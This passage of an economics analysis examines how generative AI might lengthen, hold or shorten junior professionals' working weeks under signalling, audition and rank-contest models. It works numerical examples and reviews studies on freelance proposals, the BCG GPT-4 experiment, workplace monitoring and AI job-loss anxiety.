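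However, the drop in hours is consistent with both an audition and signalling. A lawyer whose audition is over has no more information to provide, and one who is no longer competing has no reason to signal commitment. Barlevy and Neal's main argument against pure signalling is that new partners did not cut back much, as they should have if they had worked long hours as associates only to signal commitment. But Barlevy and Neal also say that partners take on client and leadership work that makes their time more valuable. That could keep hours up after signalling ends as well as after an audition.

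The surveys had other weaknesses. Many of the lawyers approached for *After the JD* did not respond, and neither survey recorded people's hours just before and after they changed jobs.

### Long hours near rivals

A rat race requires rivals, but the audition and career-concerns models do not. In *Agglomeration and Hours Worked*, Rosenthal and Strange (2006) used 1990 US census data to test for the effect of rivals. Male lawyers and judges in their thirties worked 50.3 hours a week in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and 48.3 in Hartford, Milwaukee and Sacramento. Among those in their forties, the difference almost disappeared (48.9 hours in both groups of cities).

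Rosenthal and Strange then counted each professional's rivals, meaning people of similar age and pay who did the same job nearby. They measured the reward for getting ahead by the spread of pay in that occupation and place. Where pay varied little, having more rivals went with shorter hours, probably because more people were sharing the work. Where the spread was wide enough, having more rivals went with longer hours, and this effect was much stronger for people in their thirties than in their forties. The result held when they compared people only within the same occupation and metropolitan area.

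In the three largest cities, rivals added 2.6 per cent to the hours of young male professionals, or a little over an hour a week. They added 3.3 per cent for young male lawyers and 5.9 per cent for young female lawyers. For men in their forties the effect was negative. A young male lawyer in one of these cities worked perhaps an hour and a half longer because of his rivals, in a week of about 50 hours. The estimate covers only local rivals, so it may miss pressure that is the same everywhere, but it is not evidence that rivalry explains most of a long week.

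Rosenthal and Strange considered other explanations. Big cities may make everyone more productive, or attract people who like to work. Either should lengthen the hours of 45-year-olds too, so the difference between age groups is evidence that neither is the full explanation. They could not rule out that juniors worked long hours to build skills, but argued that people can learn without working overtime. That argument is weaker for law associates, who learn much of the job by doing it. The results would also fit an ordinary promotion tournament, in which the firm rewards the most productive junior and hours are not a sign of character.

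An earlier draft, *The Urban Rat Race* (Rosenthal and Strange, 2002), also found that the extra hours caused by rivalry were associated with lower hourly pay, as one would expect if tired people were working extra hours for show. The test is weak because a salaried junior's hourly pay falls with every extra hour, however useful that hour is.

### What billing more hours leads to

In *Gender Gaps in Performance*, Azmat and Ferrer (2016) used *After the JD* to show that the hours young lawyers billed in 2006, and the revenue they brought in from new clients, predicted who would be a partner twelve years after law school. Together, these measures accounted for about 40 per cent of the gap between men and women in reaching partnership. Men billed 1,826 hours on average and women 1,677. Much of that difference came from having young children, which affected men and women differently, and from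 how strongly lawyers wanted to become partners.

The link with ambition is consistent with any explanation in which juniors work to win promotion. Encouragement from partners may also make a lawyer more ambitious, so Azmat and Ferrer checked their result using information about lawyers' lives before they started work. However, ambition mattered most for revenue from new clients, and firms have an obvious reason to promote people who bring in clients.

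Heavy billing also brings in money. The median associate's hour cost clients $200, so 150 more hours would bring in $30,000. Partners also check those hours. In the year before the survey, 13 per cent of the lawyers had some of their hours discounted by a partner, which partners do when they think the work is inadequate.

Juniors do not fully control how much they bill. Lawyers who said they received too few assignments billed less, and Barlevy and Neal suggest that partners may give more work to associates who already look promising. If so, long hours partly result from the partners' good opinion, and a study that links heavy billing to promotion will overstate how much the hours helped.

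The average man in Azmat and Ferrer's sample billed almost exactly his firm's target of 1,827 hours. If the contest had pushed most associates well past the target, the average should have been higher. But the contest could still add to unbilled hours, or firms could set the target high enough to discourage anyone who dislikes long weeks, as the employer does in Akerlof's production-line example.

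### What each account predicts for AI

These accounts predate generative AI, so applying them to it is an inference. In the career-concerns account, juniors work long hours to build a reputation. By making each hour more productive, AI would make it do more for that reputation, as long as partners credited the junior for the result. If they credited the software, juniors would have less reason to work long hours.

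In the audition model, AI would justify heavier workloads for associates if it mainly made partners more productive, and could justify lighter ones if it mainly helped experienced specialists. However, workload in that model means the number of tasks, and AI shortens tasks, so associates might complete more of them in a shorter week and still show what they can do.

Gicheva's career-ladder explanation depends on the pay gap between senior and junior jobs. If clients want one person because handing over a file takes time, software that briefs a colleague in minutes would make the work easier to share. It would make much less difference if clients want to deal with someone they already know.

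| Account | Are the extra hours wasteful? | When AI raises output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hours as a signal | Largely. Committed juniors work longer than is efficient | Hours hold steady or rise, because juniors still need to outlast the less committed |
| Career concerns | Not necessarily. Effort may be above or below the efficient level | Hours rise if partners credit juniors with the output, and fall if they credit the software |
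| Audition | No. The extra work identifies future partners | Workloads grow if partners gain most, and may shrink if experienced non-partners do. Hours may fall if tasks become much quicker |
| Taste for long hours, with a career ladder | No. People choose the hours and gain skill from them | Hours rise if the pay gap between senior and junior jobs widens |
| Continuity for clients | No. Clients value having one person who knows the file | Hours fall if handing over becomes easy, and otherwise change little |

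## What a productivity gain does to hours in the signalling model

In the model with two kinds of junior, a productivity gain can lengthen the working week, shorten it or leave it alone, depending on what the gain changes. Before AI, committed juniors in the example work 60 hours a week instead of the 50 they would prefer. With the burden of work, *k*, at 1 for the less committed, the shortest week that works as a signal is

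h = a + √(2W)

Here *a* is the value of an hour's work, and also the number of hours a week a less committed junior would choose to work without a contest. That junior would add √(2W) hours to win the prize, *W*. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Case | *a* | *W* | Week committed juniors would choose | Week they work | Extra hours caused by the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
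| Before AI | 40 | 200 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| An hour is worth 10 per cent more | 44 | 200 | 55 | 64 | 9 |
| The prize also doubles | 44 | 400 | 55 | 72.3 | 17.3 |
| The prize shrinks instead | 44 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| AI replaces juniors' effort | 30 | 200 | 37.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

### An hour of work becomes worth more

Suppose AI makes an hour of work worth 10 per cent more to a junior, through a bigger bonus or faster learning, so that *a* rises from 40 to 44. Less committed juniors now choose a 44-hour week and would still add 20 hours for the prize, so the partner needs to see 64 hours instead of 60. But committed juniors would now work 55 hours without a contest, so they work nine hours more than they want to, down from ten.

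The substitution effect causes this increase, not signalling. If partners had ignored hours, committed juniors would have gone from 50 hours to 55, a rise of five hours rather than four. In this case, the signalling contest explains only why the week was already long.

A salaried associate may get none of the gain. If AI doubles what an associate can draft in an hour, while pay and experience stay the same, then *a* is still 40. Faster drafting does not make a long week easier to fake, so as long as partners look at hours, they still need a 60-hour week to tell the two kinds of junior apart. The associate works as long as before and the firm gets the extra drafts.

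AI might also make the hours themselves easier to bear by taking over the dullest tasks. Juniors would be better off, but their week would get longer. If *k* fell by 10 per cent for both kinds of junior, the less committed would be more willing to imitate the more committed, and the shortest week that works as a signal would rise to about 65.5 hours.

### The prize grows or shrinks

AI could also make promotion more valuable. If each partner can serve more clients with AI and keeps the profit, the gap between a partnership and the next-best job widens. The prize can grow even where partners earn no more, because for some workers the prize is keeping their job. Harford imagines a company about to sack nine out of ten of its programmers, where the way to keep a job is to out-code everyone else.

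If the prize doubles to 400 while *a* is 44, less committed juniors would add 28 hours rather than 20, so committed juniors have to work about 72 hours a week. Of the 12 hours added since before AI, four come from the higher value of an hour and eight from the larger prize. Committed juniors now work 17 hours more than they would like. *Which Inequality?* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2009) finds a similar effect in contests with many prizes of different sizes. When the gap between the best and worst prizes widens, people in the low and middle ranks try harder, and most of them end up worse off.

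The prize might instead shrink, for example if clients refused to pay partners' rates for work they knew software had done. With a prize of 50, less committed juniors would work at most ten extra hours to win it, for a total of 54. Committed juniors would choose to work 55 hours even without the contest, so copying them would not be worthwhile. The partner could still tell the two kinds apart, but the contest would no longer lengthen the working week.

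### AI replaces juniors' effort

An hour of a junior's time may also become worth less, because software does much of what the junior used to do. If *a* falls to 30, less committed juniors choose 30 hours, committed ones would choose 37.5, and the shortest week that works as a signal is 50 hours, ten fewer than before AI.

The rat race has nevertheless got worse. Committed juniors now work 12.5 hours more than they want to, up from ten, and those extra hours make up a quarter of their week instead of a sixth. Less committed juniors will still add 20 hours for the prize, but committed juniors would choose to work only 7.5 of those 20 hours, down from ten. A fall in hours at a law firm or bank would therefore not prove that hours had stopped working as a signal.

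### When partners judge only the output

Some partners see the finished work but not the time it took. Suppose they judge juniors only on output, and that output is worth nothing to a junior except as a way to win promotion. A junior who gave up on promotion would then do no work, so the hours in this version are best read as hours worked to win promotion.

A less committed junior will compete as long as the burden, *k·h²/2*, is smaller than the prize. That means working up to √(2W/k) hours. If a junior produces *a* units of work an hour, the partner has to set the bar at

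a·√(2W/k)

Reaching this bar takes √(2W/k) hours, whatever *a* is. Suppose the prize *W* is 1,800 and *k* is 1 for the less committed. If juniors produce one unit an hour, the bar is 60 units and reaching it takes a 60-hour week.

Now suppose AI doubles everyone's output per hour. A less committed junior could reach the old bar in 30 hours, at a burden of 450, and win a prize worth 1,800. Everybody would reach it, so the partner would learn nothing about who is committed. The partner therefore has to raise the bar to 120 units, which again takes 60 hours. This is full absorption, meaning that the juniors produce twice as much and work the same hours. For committed juniors, whose *k* is 0.8, the prize minus the burden of the work is still 360.

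Partners raise the bar only when they realise how much an hour now produces. Until then, the first juniors to use the software can finish in 30 hours and go home. Early reports of time saved are therefore weak evidence of how long people will work once everyone has the same tools.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) describes a similar race among research assistants competing for a fixed number of doctoral places. In the model, an equal productivity gain for all assistants produces more strong applications, so any given application has a lower chance of success, and assistants may end up worse off although they produce more.

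Economics journals went through something similar long before AI. Wang cites research by Card and DellaVigna showing that submissions to the five leading journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the number of articles published fell. The acceptance rate dropped from about 15 per cent to 6 per cent, and the average published paper nearly tripled in length. These figures measure output rather than hours, and other things changed over those decades, but they are what one would expect if the standard for winning rises with what contestants can produce.

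### AI helps some juniors more than others

Experiments with AI tools have often found larger gains for weaker workers, and unequal gains change the result. Suppose that juniors differ in skill rather than in how much they mind long hours, so that *k* is 1 for everyone. The weaker junior produces 1 unit an hour and the stronger one 1.5. For a prize of 1,800, the weaker junior would work up to 60 hours and produce 60 units. The stronger junior has to work 40 hours to match that output and stand out.

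AI then raises the weaker junior's output per hour to 2 and the stronger junior's to 2.2. The weaker junior could now produce 120 units in 60 hours, so the stronger junior has to work 54.5 hours to match that. AI has raised the stronger junior's output per hour by almost half and lengthened their week by 14.5 hours. After subtracting the burden of the work, the prize is worth about 312 to the stronger junior, down from 1,000.

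The stronger junior's week is 60 hours multiplied by the ratio of the weaker junior's output per hour to the stronger one's. If AI doubled both outputs, the week would stay at 40 hours. If AI helped the stronger junior more, raising the weaker one's output per hour from 1 to 1.5 and the stronger one's from 1.5 to 3, the week would fall to 30. If AI closed the gap entirely, the stronger junior would have to work 60 hours to win and would gain nothing by winning. Partners could then no longer use output to identify the stronger one.

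*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) reaches a similar result with a fuller model, in which AI providers also set their prices. An applicant submits something the employer can see, such as a cover letter, and may also take a supervised work trial, where AI helps less. Weaker applicants save more effort than stronger ones for each unit of work the software does. The quality needed to stand out therefore rises, and it rises more the further AI narrows the difference in effort between the two groups. Reaching that higher quality can take more extra effort than the software saves.

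In one of Vaccari's numerical examples, when providers improve AI tools that applicants already have, the required quality rises by 17 per cent and the total cost of producing the signals by about 3 per cent. The employer learns nothing new, because the signals already revealed everyone's ability. Applicants can also spend more resources on signalling when several providers sell a given tool at cost than when a monopolist sells it at a profit, because low prices make imitation cheaper. But the total cost in the numerical example is still lower than without any AI, and it includes computing as well as people's effort, so it is only an indirect guide to hours.

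Stronger applicants may also decide not to compete. Over some range of quality, a weaker applicant with AI can improve a letter with less effort than a stronger one writing unaided, so a slightly better letter is not evidence of greater ability. If writing a letter good enough to prove ability takes more effort than the recognition is worth, both groups submit work of the same quality and the employer treats them all as average. In a law firm, the equivalent would be associates who stop trying to outdo each other's memos because partners can no longer tell from a memo who is good.

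According to *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026), Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) describe a setting in which the rat race reverses. When AI is abundant and people can sell output on the side, effort stops signalling ability and workers of every type invest too little in skill. This fits freelancers better than associates, because law firms and banks are unlikely to let juniors trade their work. Vaccari also reads Cetemen and Ozdenoren as showing that cheaper AI production can raise the performance needed to stand out, which is closer to the result for unequal gains.

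### A contest over rank

In the examples so far, a junior has to clear one bar, but in a status competition the reward depends on rank. Hopkins and Kornienko model a large group of people who each divide an endowment between visible performance and private use, with better prizes going to better performers. The endowment can be wealth or, if everyone has the same amount of time, output per hour. In equilibrium, people with larger endowments get better prizes. Assigning prizes directly by endowment would give the same result, but everyone above the bottom performs more than they would under direct assignment. They would all be better off if they agreed to do less.

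In this model, if everybody's endowment rises, everyone above the bottom performs more, but they do not necessarily work longer hours. An associate who produces 50 per cent more an hour but hands in only 40 per cent more work has a shorter week.

Suppose each contestant has 100 hours a week for work and free time. Output per hour runs evenly from 1 for the weakest to 2 for the strongest, prizes run evenly from 1 to 2, and each person maximises their free time multiplied by their prize. The strongest contestant then works 37.5 hours, the middle one works about 28, and the weakest, who will finish last anyway, works none. If AI doubles everyone's output per hour, they all work the same hours and produce twice as much. Prizes depend only on rank, so doubling everyone's output is equivalent to measuring it in units half the size.

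If AI instead adds 1 to everyone's output per hour, the weakest contestant's hourly output rises from 1 to 2 and the strongest's from 2 to 3. The proportional gaps between contestants shrink, so each has a better chance of overtaking the next, and they all have to work harder to keep their place. The strongest works 41.7 hours and the middle one 30, for the same prizes as before.

Whether a richer society is better off in such a contest depends on whom one compares. *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) studies people who care about their rank in spending on some visible good. In a richer society almost everyone spends more on it, and people are worse off at each level of income. An earlier version (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2002) also finds that they spend a larger share of their income on it. But these results compare people with the same income, which brings a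 lower rank in the richer society. The closest parallel in a law firm is an associate who ignores AI while everyone else adopts it, and who falls behind despite being no slower than before.

Comparing people at the same rank gives a more hopeful answer. In *Which Inequality?*, a rise in endowments benefits everyone if the lowest endowment does not fall and the gaps between people do not narrow. If the gaps narrow, with the bottom rising and the top falling, people in the middle and at the top are worse off. Hopkins and Kornienko's *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* finds that people in the middle can be worse off even when their own incomes have risen, because gains for the poorest make the competition fiercer.

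In these models, people gain from the part of the endowment they keep for private use. Extra income can buy other things, but drafting contracts faster does not make an evening off more enjoyable. If juniors care only about free time and the prize, an equal gain in output per hour leaves them as well off as before.

The results also depend on people caring only about rank. In a rank contest, changes at the top cannot affect how people further down behave, because each person only has to stay ahead of those below. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, studies people who care how far they are behind or ahead of others. If they dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, higher incomes at the top can make the middle spend more and leave it worse off, even though its own income has not changed. Hopkins notes that, with slightly different assumptions, the same model can describe a choice between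 consumption and leisure.

If one analyst at a bank did far more with AI than anyone else, the others would work the same hours as before in a contest over rank alone, but they would all work longer if their bonuses depended on how close they came to the best analyst.

### Richer workers, limited work and tired people

The two-type model assumes there is no income effect. The term *a·h* makes every extra dollar worth the same to a junior, however much the junior already earns. Keynes's forecast assumed that an extra dollar is worth less to people as they earn more, and hours respond quite differently if he was right.

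Suppose a worker's pay depends on hours and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled. The income and substitution effects then cancel, and a 10 per cent rise in hourly pay does not change how many hours a week the worker chooses to work. If an extra dollar is instead worth a quarter as much when income doubles, the same rise reduces those hours by about 3 per cent.

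The income effect also applies to the prize. Suppose that AI doubles both a partner's income and the income from the next-best job, so the prize doubles in dollars. If doubling income halves the value of a dollar, juniors would work no longer for the prize than before. If it cuts the value of a dollar to a quarter, the prize is worth half as much to them, and the 60-hour week in the output-only version falls to about 42 hours. Full absorption therefore requires promotion to keep its appeal as juniors get richer.

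The income effect may not be strong in these professions. A salaried junior does not get richer when the software gets faster, and people who want the rank itself may want it as much when they are rich, as Keynes conceded. The gain may also be temporary. Harford compares programmers with AI agents to a few alchemists who can turn lead into gold. Others are copying the method, so the alchemists should make as much gold as possible before the price collapses. A few years of higher pay give someone a strong reason to work now but only a weak one to take time off, because they add little to lifetime income. The best-paid American men also worked longer as their pay rose between 1979 and 2006, though the rewards for getting ahead may have grown as well.

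The model also assumes there is always more work to do. If AI doubles juniors' output and clients bring in no more work, partners who count only client work cannot demand twice as much from each junior. The firm has to shorten the week or cut staff. If it cuts staff, juniors who fear dismissal have more to gain from competing, which pushes their hours up again.

But juniors may be able to create work, by writing a longer memo or preparing three versions of a slide deck where one would do. Harford points out that PowerPoint led well-paid professionals to make bad slides themselves, and that email brought many low-value messages into evenings and weekends. These examples are a columnist's anecdotes, but they suggest that a shortage of client work will not necessarily shorten the week, especially where partners look at hours rather than at what clients pay for.

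Finally, the burden of work in the model rises smoothly, with no upper limit on hours, but people have to sleep. With *a* at 44 and a prize of 400, the partner needs to see about 72 hours. If nobody could work more than 65, a less committed junior who worked 65 hours would give up about 220 to win a prize worth 400. Both kinds of junior would therefore work 65 hours and the partner could not tell them apart, but a junior who cut back alone would still look uncommitted. Bankers who already work about 80 hours a week may be close to such a limit. If so, AI could not add many hours to their week, and absorption would mostly mean more work in each hour.

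### When the week lengthens, holds or shortens

In these models, AI lengthens working hours when it raises what juniors themselves gain from an hour of work, makes the prize larger, or helps weaker juniors more than stronger ones. Hours stay the same when partners judge juniors by their hours and the firm keeps the gain, or when partners judge them by output and AI raises everyone's output by the same proportion. Hours fall when a junior's hour loses value, when the prize shrinks or matters less to richer workers, or when work runs out and firms keep all their staff.

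Several of these are likely to happen at once, so the effect on hours depends on their sizes. If an hour becomes worth 10 per cent more, the prize has to fall by 36 per cent, from 200 to 128, to bring the week back from 64 hours to 60. If an hour's value falls to 30, the prize has to rise to 450 to keep the week at 60. In the output-only version, hours are proportional to the square root of the prize, so halving the week means cutting the prize to a quarter of its size.

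In that version, differences between juniors matter more than how much AI helps on average. If AI doubles everyone's output, nobody's hours change, but if it makes only the weaker junior 10 per cent more productive, the stronger one's week goes from 40 hours to 44.

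## How AI changes what employers can observe and what workers fear

AI probably changes both what a partner can see of a junior's work and how much the junior fears losing the job, though the models so far assume it changes neither. A good memo may now reflect the software's work more than the associate's, while other software can record what the associate did all day. Juniors who expect AI to eliminate their jobs may also put in more effort or less.

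### When good writing stops being evidence

Freelancer.com is a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used its records to test whether AI had weakened the proposal as a signal. They compared applications before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications.

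Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task. A proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They also measured how long workers took to apply after opening a job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

Employers could learn something about workers even from this small effort. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who took more time wrote better-tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job successfully. After ChatGPT, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish. Among proposals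 that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less time.

To estimate how losing the signal affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier period and then simulated the same market without informative proposals. In the simulation, the ablest fifth of workers won jobs 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These results depend on employers having little other information, since reputation and other visible traits explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. A partner who has worked with an associate for five years knows far more, but a partner from another department who votes on the associate after reading a few memos is closer to the position of the employers on Freelancer.com.

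When freelancers cannot show their ability, they have to compete more on price, and average pay in the simulation fell by 5 per cent. The average winning bid on the site also fell, from $113 to $108, but applications per job had more than doubled, which could also have lowered bids. Salaried associates cannot offer to work for less than their colleagues, but they can work more hours for the same salary, which lowers their hourly pay. If the parallel holds, juniors who can no longer stand out by writing well have a stronger reason to stay late.

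### The consultants who used GPT-4

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) promotes consultants largely on the basis of strict performance appraisals, and in 2023 it took part in an experiment on the kind of work those appraisals cover. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested 758 BCG consultants on tasks that senior staff had designed to resemble their daily work. About half developed ideas for a new product, which suited GPT-4, the strongest model of the time. The others worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it lay beyond what GPT-4 could reliably do. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts.

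| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: average quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product tasks: standard deviation of scores | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84 per cent | 71 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Business problem: average coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the business problem, the consultants with AI wrote more coherent answers, but their answers were more often wrong. A partner who judged the answers by how well they read would have preferred the ones that were more likely to be wrong.

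On the product tasks, consultants who had scored below average at the start improved by 43 per cent with GPT-4, and those above average by 17 per cent, according to *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to research on AI at work. However, scores varied more among consultants with AI than among those without it. Presumably the remaining differences depended less on unaided ability and more on how well each consultant used the tool. A partner could still rank the work, but would learn less from the ranking about the skill the firm used to look for.

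GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the experiment is a poor guide to which tasks AI still gets wrong. Whether AI still narrows skill gaps matters more for working hours, because stronger juniors work longer weeks when the gap narrows and partners judge juniors by output.

### Does AI still narrow the gap?

Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. Participants did better with AI, and those with less education gained substantially more. Those who used the assistant intensively did well regardless of how much time and effort they put in. An employer looking at their answers would therefore have learned less about their education and little about how hard they had tried.

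*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found a different pattern among people learning a technical subject with or without a language model. The gains went mainly to those who were good at questioning the model and checking its answers, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted how much people gained.

AI may widen the gap between more and less expert workers when it carries out a whole task instead of suggesting what to write. *Who the Agent Rewards* summarises an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People who showed little grasp of the problem reached verified success in about 15 per cent of sessions, against 28 to 33 per cent for everyone else. The analysis was observational, and the analysts judged expertise from the sessions themselves,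 so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

Both patterns could occur, with different tools or at different times. In many of the theoretical cases that Benzell and Myers (2026) study in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, better automation first reduces inequality between workers and then increases it. In a law firm, software that drafts passably might help only weak drafters, while software that drafts better than anyone might free all the new lawyers to spend their time on advice, which some do much better than others.

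Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, objects that experiments give everyone the same task, whereas a first-year associate drafts memos and a partner looks after clients. This is a good objection to comparisons between juniors and seniors, but it matters less for promotion contests, where juniors who do much the same work compete with each other.

### Longer hours or better tests

If partners learn less from memos, they may give more weight to hours, which some of them already treated as a sign of quality before AI. In the two-type model, this would shift part of the prize from good memos to long weeks. If the part that depends on hours grows from 200 to 242, the shortest week that works as a signal rises from 60 hours to 62.

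Employers can instead look for evidence that AI cannot supply. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that have little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

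Firms have better tests than a cover letter. A partner can ask an associate to defend a memo in a meeting, or set an exercise without AI. In Cruces and colleagues' experiment, the people with more education still did better in a follow-up exercise without AI, so unaided work reveals differences that assisted work hides. Firms also have a reason to check what juniors have learned, because novices who rely heavily on AI for unfamiliar tasks may not acquire the skills they need to supervise it (Shen and Tamkin 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*).

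These tests measure skill, but partners also want to know who will keep working hard after promotion. An associate who explains a contract brilliantly may still intend to leave at six every day. Better tests should therefore shorten the week where partners use hours as a rough guide to quality, but have much less effect where they want successors who will put up with long weeks.

### When software records the working day

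A partner in a law firm can already see from time sheets how long associates say they work. Managers elsewhere have had less information, but software is giving them more. ActivTrak, whose product logs what employees do on their computers, compared the working days of 9,140 office workers for an analysis covered in Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). JPMorgan now monitors keystrokes, video calls and meetings. AI makes such records more useful because it can summarise logs that no manager would have time to read. *AI and the Extended Workday* links AI to longer working days, particularly where it makes monitoring more efficient.

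If logs showed what each junior had contributed, such as who found the error in a valuation, partners would have less need to judge juniors by their hours. Most records of keystrokes and meetings are better evidence of hours than a light in an office window, but they show only that someone was busy, not that the work was good.

Better evidence of the hours people work can shorten or lengthen the working week. Suppose first that juniors can stay at their desks without doing much, and that idling halves the burden of the extra hours for a less committed junior. In the two-type model, the partner then has to see about 68 hours a week before a less committed junior no longer gains by imitating a committed one. Software that detects idling lowers this threshold to 60 hours.

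Now suppose that nobody idles but the partner notices only half of the juniors who work long weeks, perhaps because the others work at home. A long week then wins the prize only half the time, so it is worth 100 on average, and about 54 hours is enough to keep less committed juniors from imitating the committed ones. Once software reveals every long week, a long week always wins the prize, and committed juniors must again work 60 hours to distinguish themselves. Tracking therefore shortens the week in offices where people pretend to work and lengthens it where much of the work went unnoticed.

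In Holmström's career-concerns model, where extra effort pays only as long as partners cannot see it, tracking would remove the reason to overwork.

High output is hard to interpret even with good records. Willison (2026), a programmer, writes that he gets a lot done working on two or three projects at once with AI, but is mentally exhausted after an hour or two. He quotes a Harvard Business Review article warning that firms may struggle "to distinguish genuine productivity gains from unsustainable intensity". A partner who sees a junior's output double may credit talent or better software when part of the increase comes from working at an exhausting pace.

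### AI use as a display of effort

An AI tool can also log who uses it, and a firm could rank its staff by total use. This would be a poor signal by Spence's standard, because the people it should screen out could rank highly with almost no effort. For example, an associate who wants to look keen can leave an agent running overnight.

Heavy AI use may even be a sign of weak performance. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, who all had less than a year's experience. The usage rate was 39 per cent among the fifth of agents with the lowest customer ratings before the experiment, and 18 per cent among the fifth with the highest. Ranking the agents by AI use would therefore have put many of the weakest at the top.

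If superiors rewarded AI use anyway, all workers would use the tools up to the expected level and the firm would learn nothing about them from it, as in Spence's example of a useless entry requirement. This would not necessarily lengthen anyone's week, because the software does most of the extra work.

Learning to use AI well is a harder display to fake than a high number of prompts, because it takes time. According to The Jerusalem Post's *The Rat Race 2.0*, many employees are doing this learning outside office hours. Anand and Idan's results suggest that the skill is worth having. But the hours an associate spends practising at home would not show whether they do it because the skill is useful or because their rivals are practising too.

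### Fear of losing the job

Fear of AI could strengthen the contest for promotion even if no one becomes more productive, because the prize includes keeping one's job. A lecturer in management at the University of Essex argues this in an article for The Conversation, reprinted by the technology site Stuff. The lecturer says that employers in the familiar rat race go by who is still at a desk in the evening, and that workers who expect AI to bring restructuring stay longer to show they are worth keeping. As support, the lecturer cites research on how late office lights stay on in industries exposed to AI.

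The article also gives two reasons for longer hours unrelated to signalling. Employers may overestimate what AI can do and demand too much, and workers need time to learn tools that keep changing.

The lecturer refers to their own earlier research on the rat race, apparently *The rat race and working time regulation* (Jauch, 2020), a paper from the same department. In that paper too, avoiding dismissal is one of the rewards for long hours. Its argument is philosophical and not tested with data, and it predates ChatGPT.

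Fear could also reduce effort. Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation*, start from a standard economic model in which people work hard because the firm might otherwise catch them slacking and dismiss them. To keep them working, their pay must exceed what unemployment is worth to them by at least

e·(r + b + π + q)/q

Here *e* is the burden of working hard, *q* is the yearly chance that the firm catches a slacker, *b* is the ordinary yearly chance of losing the job, π is the added chance of losing it to AI, and *r* measures impatience. Suppose *e* is $100 a week, *q* is 0.5, *b* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.05. Without the AI threat, the worker needs at least $130 a week more than unemployment is worth to keep working hard. If π is 0.2, the worker needs at least $170. If the firm does not raise pay, the worker may stop trying, because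 a job that will probably disappear is hardly worth protecting.

The two arguments differ on whether hard work affects who loses a job. All analysts have a reason to stay late if their bank drops the lowest-ranked among them, but not if it closes the whole team. In the two-type model, if the threat falls only on juniors who look uncommitted, and losing the job has become bad enough to raise the prize from 200 to 288, the signalling week rises from 60 hours to 64. If there is instead a 36 per cent chance that AI will eliminate the job and the prize whatever the junior does, the expected prize falls from 200 to 128 and the week from 60 hours to 56.

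### What anxious workers in Japan reported

Yamada and colleagues, led from Keio University, tested their model on 9,117 employed people in Japan who had used AI. They surveyed them online between December 2025 and February 2026. About 17 per cent agreed at least somewhat that they were anxious about AI replacing them in their job, while 47 per cent strongly disagreed.

Pessimistic people may both fear AI and dislike their work, so a simple comparison of anxious and calm workers could mislead. To isolate the anxiety that comes from a person's job rather than their temperament, the researchers used an index of how far generative AI could do the tasks in each occupation, produced by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency.

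Greater anxiety reduced people's engagement with their work and their sense that it was meaningful, and increased their wish to quit. The survey's closest measure of effort was five questions about "quiet quitting", such as whether respondents did only the bare minimum. Anxiety had no significant effect on the answers in the main analysis. In a check with a simpler statistical method, anxious workers withheld more effort, but the effect on the wish to quit disappeared.

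Yamada and colleagues suggest that Japanese workers keep up their effort because slacking would mark them as expendable, much as the Essex lecturer would expect. They may be right, but the lack of a significant effect does not show that they are. The full-sample results range from no change in effort to reduced effort, and none shows that fear makes people work harder.

Part of the apparent effect of fear could also be an effect of duller work. The index gives high scores to clerical jobs, which may have been less engaging than other work long before AI. The analysis adjusted for education and type of employment but could not compare people within the same broad occupation.

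The self-employed were an exception in that the anxious among them were more engaged and less inclined to quit. They have a reason to protect their business, and no employer who could close their team. But the result is weak, because there were only 587 of them and the index barely predicted their anxiety.

Among workers aged 35 or under, who are closest in age to junior lawyers and bankers, anxiety increased the wish to quit and worsened mental health. Juniors who want to leave may not work less, because a record of long hours can help them get their next job. The survey cannot show whether wanting to leave reduces hours, because its analysis used daily working hours only as a control variable. Few respondents can have faced an up-or-out rule, either.

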